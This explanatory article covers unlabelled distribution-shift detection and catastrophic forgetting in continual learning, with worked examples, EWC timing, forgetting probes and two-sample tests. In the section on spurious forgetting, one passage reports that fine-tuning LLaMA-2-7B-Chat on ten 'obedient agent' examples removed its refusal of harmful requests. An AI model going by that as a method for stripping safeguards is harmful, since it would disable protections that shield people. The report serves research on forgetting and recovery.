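# Detecting distribution shift without labels in continual learning

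## Continual learning, shifting data and two meanings of "without labels"

Continual learning is the training of one machine-learning model on a stream of data over time so that it keeps what it learned earlier. The more usual practice is to collect a dataset, train a model on it in shuffled order, then freeze and deploy the model, assuming that future data will be of the same kind. A continual learner has no fixed dataset, and the source of its data can change during training. Distribution shift is a change in the probability distribution that produces the data. In many applications nobody announces such a change, so the learner must either detect it from the data or operate without that information.

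For example, software connected to a camera above a road crossing might classify passing objects as cars, bicycles or pedestrians. The software starts learning on a summer morning, but by late evening the images are dark and full of headlight glare. Some months later, electric scooters begin to appear, and they fit none of the three classes. Nightfall and the scooters are both distribution shifts, but they change the data in different ways, and a monitoring program that detects one may miss the other.

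### The stream

At each time step t, the learner receives a small batch of examples, each consisting of an input x (an image from the camera) and a class label y (the correct answer for that image, such as "bicycle"). The examples come from a distribution p_t(x, y), which can change from one step to the next. *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this formulation and adds that the learner gets no notice of when or how p_t changes. A step at which p_t changes is a change point, and a stretch of the stream whose data come from one distribution is a task. Sorting road users by day and sorting them by night therefore count as two tasks, even though the job is the same.

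Events within a step follow a fixed order, which *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* (2024) sets out. The inputs arrive, the model predicts, the true labels arrive, and a comparison of the two gives the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. Training then adjusts the model's weights θ by a gradient step,

θ_new = θ_old − η g,

where g is the gradient of the loss (the direction in which small changes to the weights raise the loss fastest) and η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Since the prediction comes before the update, the loss is a fair measurement on data new to the model.

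In the online version of the problem, the learner trains on each example once and then no longer has access to it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) also calls this setting "single-pass-through-data". At the crossing, the learner cannot return at midnight to the morning's images, except for the few it may have stored.

The goal is low expected loss under every distribution met so far, with usable predictions at any moment. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, writes this goal as a sum of expected losses, one for each task. The gradient step does not match it, because g is computed from the current batch alone. After dark, the update uses no daylight data, and neural networks in this position tend to lose their earlier skill quickly, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

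### Which labels are missing

"Without labels" means different things in continual learning and in drift detection. In continual learning, it usually means without task labels, which are outside signals of which task the data belong to or when the task changes. Continual learning without task labels is called task-free learning, and *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) describes it as adaptation without any external signal of a shift. Class labels are normally still provided. The crossing software, for example, receives labels for images that show bicycles but no signal that night has fallen. In drift detection, an "unsupervised" method works without class labels, using the inputs or the model's own outputs.

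Task labels can be absent to different degrees. van de Ven and colleagues list four things that "task agnostic" can mean: the task is unknown at test time, the task is unknown during training, task switches are unannounced, or there is no discrete set of tasks. *The impact of model size on catastrophic forgetting in Online Continual Learning* distinguishes a "task-agnostic" learner, which is not told which task a sample belongs to, from a "boundary-agnostic" one, which is not told when the distribution changes. A learner can have the boundaries without the task identities. For example, a light sensor that fired at dusk and dawn would give the crossing software its boundaries, but the software would still have to work out that the second night resembles the first.

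Class labels can also reveal the current task when every task has its own classes. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* (Zeno, Golan and colleagues, 2018) used this in its "labels trick", which trains only the outputs for classes present in the current batch. The trick raised average accuracy from about 20% to about 50% on Split MNIST, a benchmark that divides handwritten digits into successive tasks of two digits each. Withholding task labels on such a benchmark does not hide task changes from a detector with access to the class labels, because it can check for unfamiliar ones. Nightfall at the crossing provides no such clue, because the same three classes continue.

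Class labels are also expensive and often arrive late. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) calls labeling every data point unrealistic in production because data arrive so quickly. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues point out that monitoring a model's performance is impractical when labels take a long time to arrive. Work on streams that lack both kinds of label is much rarer. *Contrastive Learning for Online Semi-Supervised General Continual Learning* (2022) named only one earlier system that handled scarce or absent class labels in a single-pass stream without task boundaries, an online clustering method called STAM.

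What a learner can compute depends on which label is missing:

| Quantity | Class labels but no task labels | Inputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the current batch | Yes | Only a loss that needs no class labels, such as the error in reconstructing the input |
| Gradient of the loss | Yes | Only for a loss of that kind |
| Confidence of the predictions | Yes | Yes |
| Share of each class in the batch | Yes | Only the share of each predicted class |
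| Statistics of the inputs, or of the features a network extracts from them | Yes | Yes |

Some learners don't fit neatly into one column because they derive a training signal from the data. In *Task-Free Continual Learning*, Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018) trained a model to tell actors apart while it processed episodes of television series. In one version, they used no human labels and instead defined a loss from the fact that two faces in the same frame must belong to different people.

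### Which part of the distribution changes

The joint distribution of images x and classes y can be factored in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) and p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y). p(x) describes how often each kind of image appears, p(y | x) gives the probability of each class for a given image, p(y) gives the class proportions, and p(x | y) describes what images in each class look like. The common kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

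- Covariate shift: p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. The images grow darker, but the right answer for any particular image is what it always was.
- Label shift: p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. In the school holidays fewer bicycles cross, and each looks as bicycles did before.
- Concept shift: p(y | x) changes. The city decides to count electric bicycles as motor vehicles, and an image that used to have one correct answer now has another.
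- Arrival of a new class: p(y) for some class rises from zero to a positive value, as with the scooters.

The names for these shifts vary. Many authors call covariate shift "virtual drift" and concept shift "real drift", and use "concept drift" for any change. In *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), Webb, Hyde and colleagues complained of inconsistent terms and gave "prior probability shift" as another name for a change in p(y | x), while *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses the same phrase for a change in the class proportions.

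Real shifts rarely involve only one type of change. Nightfall darkens the images, but it also causes some label shift because fewer people walk at night. Label shift usually changes p(x) too, because p(x) is a mixture of what the classes look like, weighted by how common each class is. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* adds that moving every input in the same direction can be enough to cause concept shift. For example, a grey blur may belong to one class in full light and to another when the whole scene is darker.

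The hard case for a detector without class labels is a concept shift that leaves p(x) unchanged. In an example from Webb and colleagues, a factory makes two products in equal amounts, and 10% of each are defective. The factory then improves the first product, and its defect rate falls to 5%. Someone who records only which product comes off the line will count equal numbers of each both before and after the change. No statistical test on these records can detect the shift, because the inputs follow the same distribution throughout. Input-only detectors therefore assume that p(x) and p(y | x) often change together, an assumption *Time to Retrain?* states explicitly. This is reasonable for the camera at nightfall but not for the city's new rule about electric bicycles.

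Class labels remove this blind spot, but detectors that use them to track the loss can miss changes in p(x). If the crossing software handles misty images as well as clear ones, its loss stays flat when mist comes in, although p(x) has changed. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) accordingly treats label-based detectors as reliable only when a change in the model's performance is a dependable sign of drift. In *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) consider the loss a sensible guide for deciding when to update a model but generally unsuitable for monitoring whether the data have changed, because its connection to drift depends heavily on the model and the setup. A continual learner has to do some of both, because it must stay accurate on old distributions as well as the new one, and the loss on tonight's batch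 doesn't directly measure accuracy in daylight.

### How fast the change comes

An abrupt change completes itself between one step and the next: a technician swaps the camera for a different model. In a gradual change the old and new distributions coexist for a while, and the share of the new one grows. If f_t is that share, then

p_t = (1 − f_t) p_old + f_t p_new,

with f_t rising from 0 to 1. This would describe a crossing where the city phases in a second camera, which supplies a tenth of the images at first and later all of them. Dusk is different, because there is no mixture of noon images and midnight images at half past eight, only images of an intermediate darkness. Cerqueira and colleagues call this third pattern incremental. Zeno and colleagues draw the same distinction and illustrate the incremental case with pictures of cheetahs that slowly turn into cats. In both slow patterns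 a single change point is partly a convention, and one has to say whether it marks the start of the transition or the end.

In recurring change, a distribution from earlier in the stream returns, as happens at every nightfall after the first. This matters more to a continual learner than to most systems, because a learner that can still handle night images has little to relearn. Webb and colleagues also describe "blips", in which a new distribution briefly replaces the old one, as when a lorry parks in front of the camera for two minutes. An alarm would be correct because the distribution has changed, but a learner that adapted to the lorry might perform worse as a result.

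### Alarms and what follows them

A false alarm is an alarm raised when no change has occurred, and the detection delay is the number of steps between a change and its alarm. Reducing false alarms generally lengthens the delay, and shortening the delay generally produces more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) show this in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* on a simulated stream of random numbers with standard deviation 1. The mean moves from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to see by eye. They ran a cumulative-sum test, which adds up evidence of change over time. With the alarm threshold at 2, the test detected the change 60 observations late. With a threshold of 1, it would have detected the change sooner, but it also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

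Once a detector signals a shift, the learner can protect old knowledge in several ways. Replay stores some past examples in a small replay buffer and mixes them into later training, so the loss has one part for current data and one for old data. Weight regularisation adds a penalty for changing weights that were important for earlier tasks, typically a sum of terms Ω_i (θ_i − θ*_i)², where θ* is a saved copy of the weights (a checkpoint) and Ω_i estimates the importance of weight i. Adapters are small trainable modules inside a large pretrained network whose own weights stay frozen. When the data change, the learner can freeze one adapter and add another.

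These methods differ in how much they depend on knowing the change point. The penalty needs a checkpoint saved at a suitable time, usually the end of a task, and a learner that adds adapters needs a signal for when to start the next one. Replay can run continuously without one, although van de Ven and colleagues note that some methods update their memory buffer only at task boundaries.

### Where the problem came from

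Manufacturers faced a version of this problem first. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs introduced charts on which an inspector plots measurements from a production line and looks for points outside fixed limits. The basic chart judges each measurement separately, so it makes poor use of weak evidence that persists over many measurements. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum test to make better use of such evidence. Xie and colleagues report that its advantage over Shewhart's chart is largest for small changes.

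Machine learning researchers studied the problem as concept drift. *Beyond Incremental Processing* (Schlimmer and Granger, 1986) presented STAGGER, a program for learning concepts that change over time. When a prediction fails, such a program has to distinguish noise from the start of a drift, which is a form of the trade-off between false alarms and delay. Much of the later work on drifting streams aimed to keep a model accurate on current data, which is easier than keeping it accurate on both current and past data.

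Most deep-learning research on continual learning assumed that the system knew its task boundaries until two groups dropped the assumption in 2018, each presenting its work as a first. Zeno and colleagues stored a mean and an uncertainty for every weight and updated both at each step using an approximation of Bayes' rule, so their method did not need to detect task switches or handle them specially. However, they made repeated passes over the training data. Aljundi and colleagues, whose paper gave task-free continual learning its name, trained on a stream with a buffer of at most 100 examples and used rises and falls in the loss to decide when to recompute the importance of the weights.

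## What an unnoticed change does to earlier learning

When the distribution changes and the learner does not notice, training simply continues on the new data. A model with two weights is small enough to show by hand what happens to earlier learning. Its answer to an input x = (x₁, x₂) is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. After each example, training makes the smallest change to the weights that produces the target exactly:

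w_new = w_old + (target − answer) x / (x₁² + x₂²).

This is a gradient step on the squared error, with a step length that removes the whole error at once. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, analysed continual learning under this rule. Suppose that each of three examples is a task of its own:

| Training example | Answer before the update | Weights after it | Answer to (1, 1) after it |
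|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 1), target 2 | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Input (1, 0), target 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Input (0, 1), target 0 | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The second input uses only the first weight, so training changes only that weight, and the answer to (1, 1) drops from 2 to 1. The second weight is still 1, half the first target. It would be 3 if that target had been 6, so anyone who knew the training procedure could recover the target by doubling this weight. The third example sets the weights to (0, 0) whatever the first target was, so the target can no longer be recovered from them. A copy of the weights saved at the first change, when they were (1, 1), would still give the answer 2.

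The loss at the second step was avoidable. The weights (0, 2) fit the first two examples, but training moved to the nearest weights that fit the second example alone. If the two examples had kept alternating, the error on (1, 1) would have halved with each round, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25, and the weights would have approached (0, 2). The model lacks the capacity to fit all three examples, because the last two require both weights to be zero and the first requires them to add up to 2. A larger model, with a third weight on the product x₁x₂, could fit them.

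The amount of forgetting also depends on how the inputs overlap. For two tasks, Evron and colleagues prove that the worst-case forgetting after a single pass is proportional to cos²θ (1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between the tasks' inputs. It is zero when the inputs point in the same direction or at right angles, and it peaks at 45 degrees, the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0). If the tasks keep returning in a fixed cycle, forgetting shrinks towards zero. One of their examples is a pedestrian detector that trains through morning, noon, evening and night, much like the camera at the crossing. If every task comes only once, in an arbitrary order, the worst case approaches total forgetting as the number of tasks grows. The proofs assume that one set of weights fits every task, which is not true of the three examples above.

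### How much large models lose

In *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results for two pretrained language models on a stream of 15 text tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news item. The baseline trains a LoRA adapter (small low-rank matrices added to the pretrained weights) on the tasks in sequence, with no protection for earlier ones. At the end of the stream, average accuracy over all 15 tasks was 4.2% for T5-Large and 65.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. With replay of stored examples, the two models reached 73.6% and 73.5%. Without replay, accuracy was therefore about 69 points lower for T5-Large and about eight points lower for LLaMA-3.1-8B, so the severity of forgetting depends heavily on the model.

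T5-Large's average score of 4.2% over the 15 tasks is too low for lost knowledge alone to explain. Several of the tasks have only two possible answers, and random guessing between them would score about 50%. A model would also average 4.2% if it scored 63% on the last task and zero on all the others. T5-Large had probably started to answer every question with the labels of recent tasks, so it may have retained more of the earlier tasks than its answers showed.

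It is less clear why the two models differ so much. LLaMA-3.1-8B is much larger, and spare capacity reduces forgetting in controlled experiments. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model trained on 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter improved in Spanish without getting worse at English. One trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had little spare capacity left and could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other. The same tradeoff occurs in the two-weight model at its third example.

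The learning rate also affects forgetting. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models to the same loss on Spanish, those with lower learning rates forgot less English but needed more steps. Han and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 for their own method on T5-Large and 0.0001 on LLaMA-3.1-8B. If the plain sequential runs used similar rates, part of the gap between the models comes from the learning rate.

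### Protection that depends on the boundary

Several standard defences against forgetting work only if the system acts at the right moment. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a form of weight regularisation, and *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) counts it among the most popular methods in the field. It trains on the loss

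L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_k Σ_i F_i^(k) (θ_i − θ_i^(k))².

L_new is the loss on the current data, k indexes the earlier tasks, and i indexes the weights. The anchor θ_i^(k) is the value of weight i at the end of task k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i^(k) is a Fisher value, which *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) defines as the average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)² over the task's data. F_i^(k) is large when a small change in weight i would greatly change the model's predictions.

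The anchors and the Fisher values both depend on timing. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) derives both from the weights directly after training on task k. The Fisher values also require examples from that task. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) points out that the system must therefore compute them when the task ends or keep a buffer of old examples. The exact calculation draws y from the model's own predictions, so it needs old inputs but no class labels. Common shortcuts use the true labels instead.

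The two-weight model shows the effect of a late anchor. If its output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, each weight's Fisher value is the average of x_i² over the task's inputs. Suppose first that the system saves its anchor on time, after the first example. The anchor is (1, 1) and both Fisher values are 1. Training on the second example with λ = 1 then settles at (0.5, 1), which gives 1.5 for the first input (target 2) and 0.5 for the second (target 0). EWC misses the perfect solution (0, 2) because it penalizes changes to each weight separately, so the second weight doesn't rise to offset the fall in the first.

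Suppose the system detects the change only after it has learned the second example. The anchor is (0, 1), and the Fisher values are 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, because the input (1, 0) does not use the second weight. The penalty therefore keeps the first weight at its current value of zero and leaves the second free to change. Learning the third example reduces the second weight to zero, and nothing remains of what was learned from the first target. The penalty stays at zero throughout, so its value does not reveal the forgetting.

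Obtaining Fisher values with less computation does not remove this problem. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) replaces the Fisher values with the running average of squared gradients that many optimisers already keep, and this did slightly better than the usual calculation in three continual-learning set-ups. The average is available at every step, but after a missed change it soon describes the new data.

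Even with correct boundaries, EWC often protects only part of what the model learned. *Fishers for Free?* restricted its tests to learners that are told which task they are working on, because earlier work had found EWC weak in other settings. Han and colleagues report that T5-Large scored 44.8% when trained using EWC with access to the boundaries, compared with 4.2% for unprotected training and 73.6% for replay.

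A teacher snapshot is a frozen copy of the model from the end of the old task. During later training, an extra loss term penalises differences between the learner's outputs and the copy's, so these targets require no class labels. Marek and colleagues used a version of this on a small language model that learned four tasks in turn: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1000. Before each new task, they froze a copy and used it to generate examples of the earlier tasks for the learner to train on. This eliminated forgetting, whereas accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed without it. The procedure works only if the copy predates the new task. In the two-weight model, a teacher frozen at (0, 1) outputs 1 for the input (1, 1), and training the learner to match it would preserve that wrong answer.

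A neural network can reach this state quickly. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 training steps on a new one. If a detector had raised its alarm at that point and the system had then frozen a teacher, the teacher would have correctly answered about 10% of questions from the old task.

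A replay buffer that keeps only the latest N examples also has a deadline, because it contains nothing from before the change once N new examples have arrived. Suppose a technician swaps the camera at the crossing and the new one supplies an image every second. A buffer of 1,000 images loses its last image from the old camera in under 17 minutes. An alarm before then could stop the buffer from discarding the remaining old images, but a later alarm would come after they were all gone. Copies of the weights saved at regular intervals have the same problem if the system deletes the older ones, as the method in *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (Titsias, Sygnowski and Chen, 2020) does. A buffer that samples evenly from the whole stream avoids the deadline, although its share of examples from any one period shrinks as the stream grows.

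### Whether the loss is permanent

Catastrophic forgetting is permanent only if the old data are gone and neither the current weights nor a saved copy retains the information. The two-weight model meets this condition after its third example, if nobody saved a copy, but not after its second. Accuracy on the old task is not enough to tell whether the forgetting is permanent, because the model can give a wrong answer either way.

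Faster relearning is one sign that information has survived. After its second example, the two-weight model is only 1 away from the first target, while a new model would be 2 away. Psychologists have measured this effect in human memory since Ebbinghaus in 1885. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reviews early work that found it in neural networks too. In some of those experiments, training on unrelated material was enough to bring back forgotten associations.

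A second test bypasses the network's output layer. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) trained an image classifier on ten successive tasks of ten classes each, with no protection against forgetting. Accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%. They then froze the network and trained a linear probe, a new linear classifier, on its hidden representations of the first task's images. The probe reached 64.8% accuracy. In a separate two-task experiment, the network's own accuracy fell from 85% to about 64%, while probe accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%.

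A high probe score reflects more than memory, because the probe learns from labelled old examples and can use general visual features that the network picked up from later tasks. When Davari and colleagues repeated the ten-task experiment in a single pass over the data, the network scored only 18.6% on the first task immediately after learning it. The probe scored 39.8% on that task after all ten, and retention alone cannot explain that score. Comparing probe accuracy before and after new training, as in the two-task experiment, gives better evidence of what the network retained. *Erased, but Not Gone*, a 2026 study of deliberate unlearning, found a similar gap between outputs and representations. Several methods reduced an image classifier's accuracy on an unwanted class to zero, but linear probes could still identify the class.

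Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call forgetting shallow if a linear probe can recover the lost performance and deep if the representations no longer separate the old classes. They varied the size of the replay buffer across three image benchmarks and several networks. A small buffer prevented deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting declined only gradually and disappeared when the buffer held nearly all the old data. Pretrained networks showed negligible deep forgetting even with very little replay.

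Their theory also explains how a surviving trace can fade. Late in training, what remains of the old classes lies in directions that the current task does not use, much as the second example did not use the second weight. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, multiplies the average position of an old class in these directions by 1 − ηc per step, where η is the learning rate and c is the strength of the decay. If ηc is 0.00001, this part of the trace halves about every 69,000 steps. Turning weight decay off does not necessarily help, because it also limits the growth of the new classes' representations, and that growth makes the old trace harder to read.

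A language model can retain almost all the facts it has learned and still fail to produce them. Zheng and colleagues tested this with invented biographies, which let them control what their model knew. The old task was to learn facts about 100,000 people and answer questions about them. The new task was to answer questions about 20,000 other people. After accuracy on the old task collapsed to 10%, they retrained the model on half of the old questions for one epoch and tested it on the other half. A model can't learn one person's birthday by practicing on another's, so if it had lost the facts, its accuracy on the second half would have stayed near zero. Instead, accuracy was close to 100% when they retrained models saved during the first 150 steps of the new task, and 96% when they retrained the model from the end of it.

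Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question. They saw the same pattern in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Its score on a test of refusing harmful requests fell from 100% to zero after fine-tuning on ten examples that recast the model as an obedient agent. Fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals then brought the score back to about 99%. Preventing the loss was harder than reversing it. In the biography experiments, freezing the network's bottom layers raised final accuracy on the old task from 11% to 44%, while the other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22%.

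Palit and colleagues found that forgetting can partly reverse without any old data. They trained a language model on two groups of invented people, A and B, drawing each group's hometowns, employers and other attributes from a different half of the possible answers. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of facts about A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then began a slow, permanent decline. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

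The collapse happens because questions about different people share the same form. At first, what the new examples have in common is that their answers lie in B's half, and training pushes the internal representations in that direction. In a simplified model, the representation h_a of an old fact a moves at the rate

dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄,

where α measures how much all questions have in common and δ̄ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the representations of the new facts. The right-hand side does not depend on a, so all the old facts move together and remain distinguishable from each other, but the output layer now favours B's answers. Later, as the model learns the new facts one by one, the common shift gets in the way. A normalisation layer, which fixes the length of each representation, then causes training to withdraw the shift. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating,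 and these produce the lasting decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

Palit and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, with 422 facts that it could already recall. Recall of these facts recovered when the new facts were arbitrary details about invented people. It did not recover when the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, because the kind of product helps predict the kind of company and the common shift therefore remains useful. In both cases, removing the largest component from the update to each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. They studied only one pretrained model, and they expect spontaneous recovery to be weaker on real data.

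These results mean that a late alarm can still be useful when a system has missed a change, particularly if it uses a large pretrained model. But most of the recoveries relied on something saved from before the change. Probes and retraining need old examples with class labels, and the edit to OLMo 2 needs a copy of the earlier weights to calculate the update. A system that has kept neither may still hold the information but have no practical way to use it. Until somebody repairs the model, its answers on the old task are wrong whether the forgetting is shallow or deep.

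### Loss of plasticity

A continual learner can also become worse at learning new things. This is loss of plasticity, the subject of work by Dohare and colleagues in 2024, and it is a different fault from forgetting. Adel defines stability as the ability to retain existing knowledge and plasticity as the ability to learn something new. The difference is easiest to see in terms of A_{i,j}, the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Forgetting of task j is a drop from A_{j,j}, its accuracy when the learner had just finished it, to a lower A_{m,j} after the last task m. The usual summary is backward transfer,

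BWT = (1/(m − 1)) Σ_{j<m} (A_{m,j} − A_{j,j}),

which is negative when the learner has forgotten. Loss of plasticity would appear in A_{j,j} itself, as a growing shortfall against a new model trained only on task j.

The two-weight model completely forgets its first target but fits every new example exactly, so it has lost no plasticity. A model whose weights never change forgets nothing but can't learn anything new. Fixing lost plasticity can also cause forgetting, because resetting the weights would erase everything the model had learned. Backward transfer is hard to use on a stream with unannounced changes because it requires known task boundaries, so Han and colleagues leave it out and report only the final average accuracy.

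Protection against forgetting can reduce the ability to learn even when the network itself is undamaged. Davari and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then on indoor scenes. It scored 56.9% on the scenes without a penalty, 52.5% with an EWC penalty strength of λ = 500, and 42.1% with λ = 8,000. The strongest penalty preserved the earlier tasks best. *SLE-FNO* (2026) notes that the penalty sums over all earlier tasks, and that large Fisher values or a large λ can make later tasks slower or harder to learn. If every alarm adds a set of anchors, a false alarm in the middle of a task ties the model to weights that it has not finished training.

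## Comparing incoming data with the recent past

A monitoring program can compare a continual learner's latest inputs with earlier ones and raise an alarm if the two sets seem to come from different distributions. This requires no task or class labels.

### The two-sample question

Statisticians call this the two-sample problem. Given a reference window of inputs from a distribution p and a current window from a distribution q, the task is to decide whether p and q are the same. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the usual procedure. The statistician chooses a significance level α, the acceptable probability of a false alarm. The test then computes a statistic that tends to be large when p and q differ, and a p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if p and q are the same. A p-value below α triggers the alarm. The power of the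 test is the probability of an alarm when p and q differ.

The simplest statistic is the difference between the averages of the two windows. Suppose that the program at the crossing measures the brightness of each image, in units that give brightness a standard deviation of 1. With n images in each window, chance alone gives the difference between the averages a standard deviation of √(2/n). A false-alarm rate of 1% puts the threshold at 2.576 of these standard deviations in either direction. To cross it 90% of the time, the true shift δ must lie another 1.282 beyond it, so each window needs

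n = 2 (2.576 + 1.282)² / δ²

images. A shift of half a standard deviation (δ = 0.5) takes about 120 images per window. A shift of 0.1, the size that Xie and colleagues simulated, takes nearly 3,000.

These figures hold only if every image in the current window was taken after the change. If half of its 120 images come from before the change, the average moves by only 0.25 and the chance of an alarm drops from 90% to about 26%. The images must also be independent. A car that waits ten seconds at the crossing appears in ten consecutive images, so 120 images of slow traffic may contain only about a dozen independent observations. A test that treats them as 120 independent observations will have a false alarm rate far above its significance level.

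### Maximum mean discrepancy

A test on averages misses any change that doesn't affect the average. For example, a dark scene with bright headlights can have the same average brightness as a dull afternoon. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) uses a statistic that responds to any difference between two distributions, p and q. The distributions differ exactly when some function of the input has a different average under p than under q. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is the largest difference between the two averages over a limited class of smooth functions.

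The class that Gretton and colleagues chose makes it unnecessary to search for the best function. The answer depends only on a kernel k(a, b), which measures how similar two inputs are:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y),

where E is an average, x and x′ are independent draws from p, and y and y′ are independent draws from q. A common kernel is exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first two terms are the average similarity within each distribution, and the third subtracts the similarity between them. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if p and q are the same. Some other kernels are weaker: a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions that share a mean and variance.

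Suppose the reference window contains the numbers 0 and 1, the current window contains 2 and 3, and σ is 1. The similarity within each window is 0.37, and the average similarity between them is 0.10, so the estimate of MMD² is 0.37 + 0.37 − 0.20, or about 0.53. A permutation test checks whether this is large by pooling the numbers and dividing them in other ways. Putting 0 and 2 in one window and 1 and 3 in the other gives −0.52, and pairing 0 with 3 gives −0.02. The estimate can be negative because it leaves out each number's similarity to itself. The real division has the highest value of the three, so the p-value is one third, and four numbers are far too few to justify an alarm. With larger windows, the program tries a random selection of regroupings, and it needs at least 99 of them to get a p-value as low as 1%.

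Computing every pairwise similarity takes time proportional to the square of the window size. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol and had to restrict the exact calculation to samples of 3,000 rows. They also used an approximation that turns each row into 200 random features and compares the average features of the two windows. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of rows, and it processed a window of about 2.75 million rows in under three seconds.

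### Training a classifier to separate old from new

Lopez-Paz and Oquab turn the two-sample question into a classification problem. Their method marks each input by the window it came from, 0 for reference and 1 for current, so it requires no human labelling. It then shuffles the inputs, trains a classifier on some of them and measures accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are the same, accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n held-out inputs. With 200 held-out images and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm threshold is about 58%.

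If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the power of the test is approximately

Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is 2.326 for a 1% false-alarm rate. For the half-standard-deviation shift in brightness, even the best possible classifier is right only 59.9% of the time. Reaching 90% power then takes about 330 held-out images, or 165 from each window, in addition to those used for training. The comparison of averages needed 120 per window, but somebody had to know that average brightness was the thing to watch. The classifier can discover the difference for itself.

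The classifier can also detect differences that do not matter. If the camera prints the time in the corner of each image, the classifier can separate the windows perfectly even when nothing else has changed. Pullu and colleagues had a similar problem with a test that examined each table column separately. Columns that behaved like row identifiers triggered an alarm in every window, whether or not the researchers had introduced a change. An advantage of the classifier is that a person can look at the images it most confidently marks as new, and would soon notice the timestamp or the scooters.

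### Testing a network's features or outputs

The third approach passes the inputs through a trained network and compares the outputs. In black box shift detection, the program collects the class probabilities that a classifier assigns to the images in each window. For each class, it then runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which plots the fraction of values below each level for both windows and measures the largest gap between the two curves. Because each additional test adds a chance of a false alarm, a Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests. With three classes at the crossing and α = 1%, an alarm requires a p-value below 0.33% for at least one class.

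The comparison needs no class labels, although training the classifier did. It also needs no new training for each window, which is why *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) prefers tests on outputs and features to trained classifiers and learned kernels. The drawback is that many different inputs produce the same output. If the crossing software classifies scooters as bicycles with its usual confidence, the class probabilities may barely change when scooters arrive.

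A continual learner's outputs change when its weights change, not only when the data does, so probabilities recorded last week are a poor reference for today's. The program can store the reference images and pass them through the current model, or it can use a separate network whose weights stay frozen.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, carried out an influential comparison of these methods on two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They altered the test images in several ways, such as adding noise, rotating them, removing examples of one class or making adversarial changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the change and the share of images affected, with α at 5%. The share of shifts detected, averaged over both collections, was as follows:

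| Method | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
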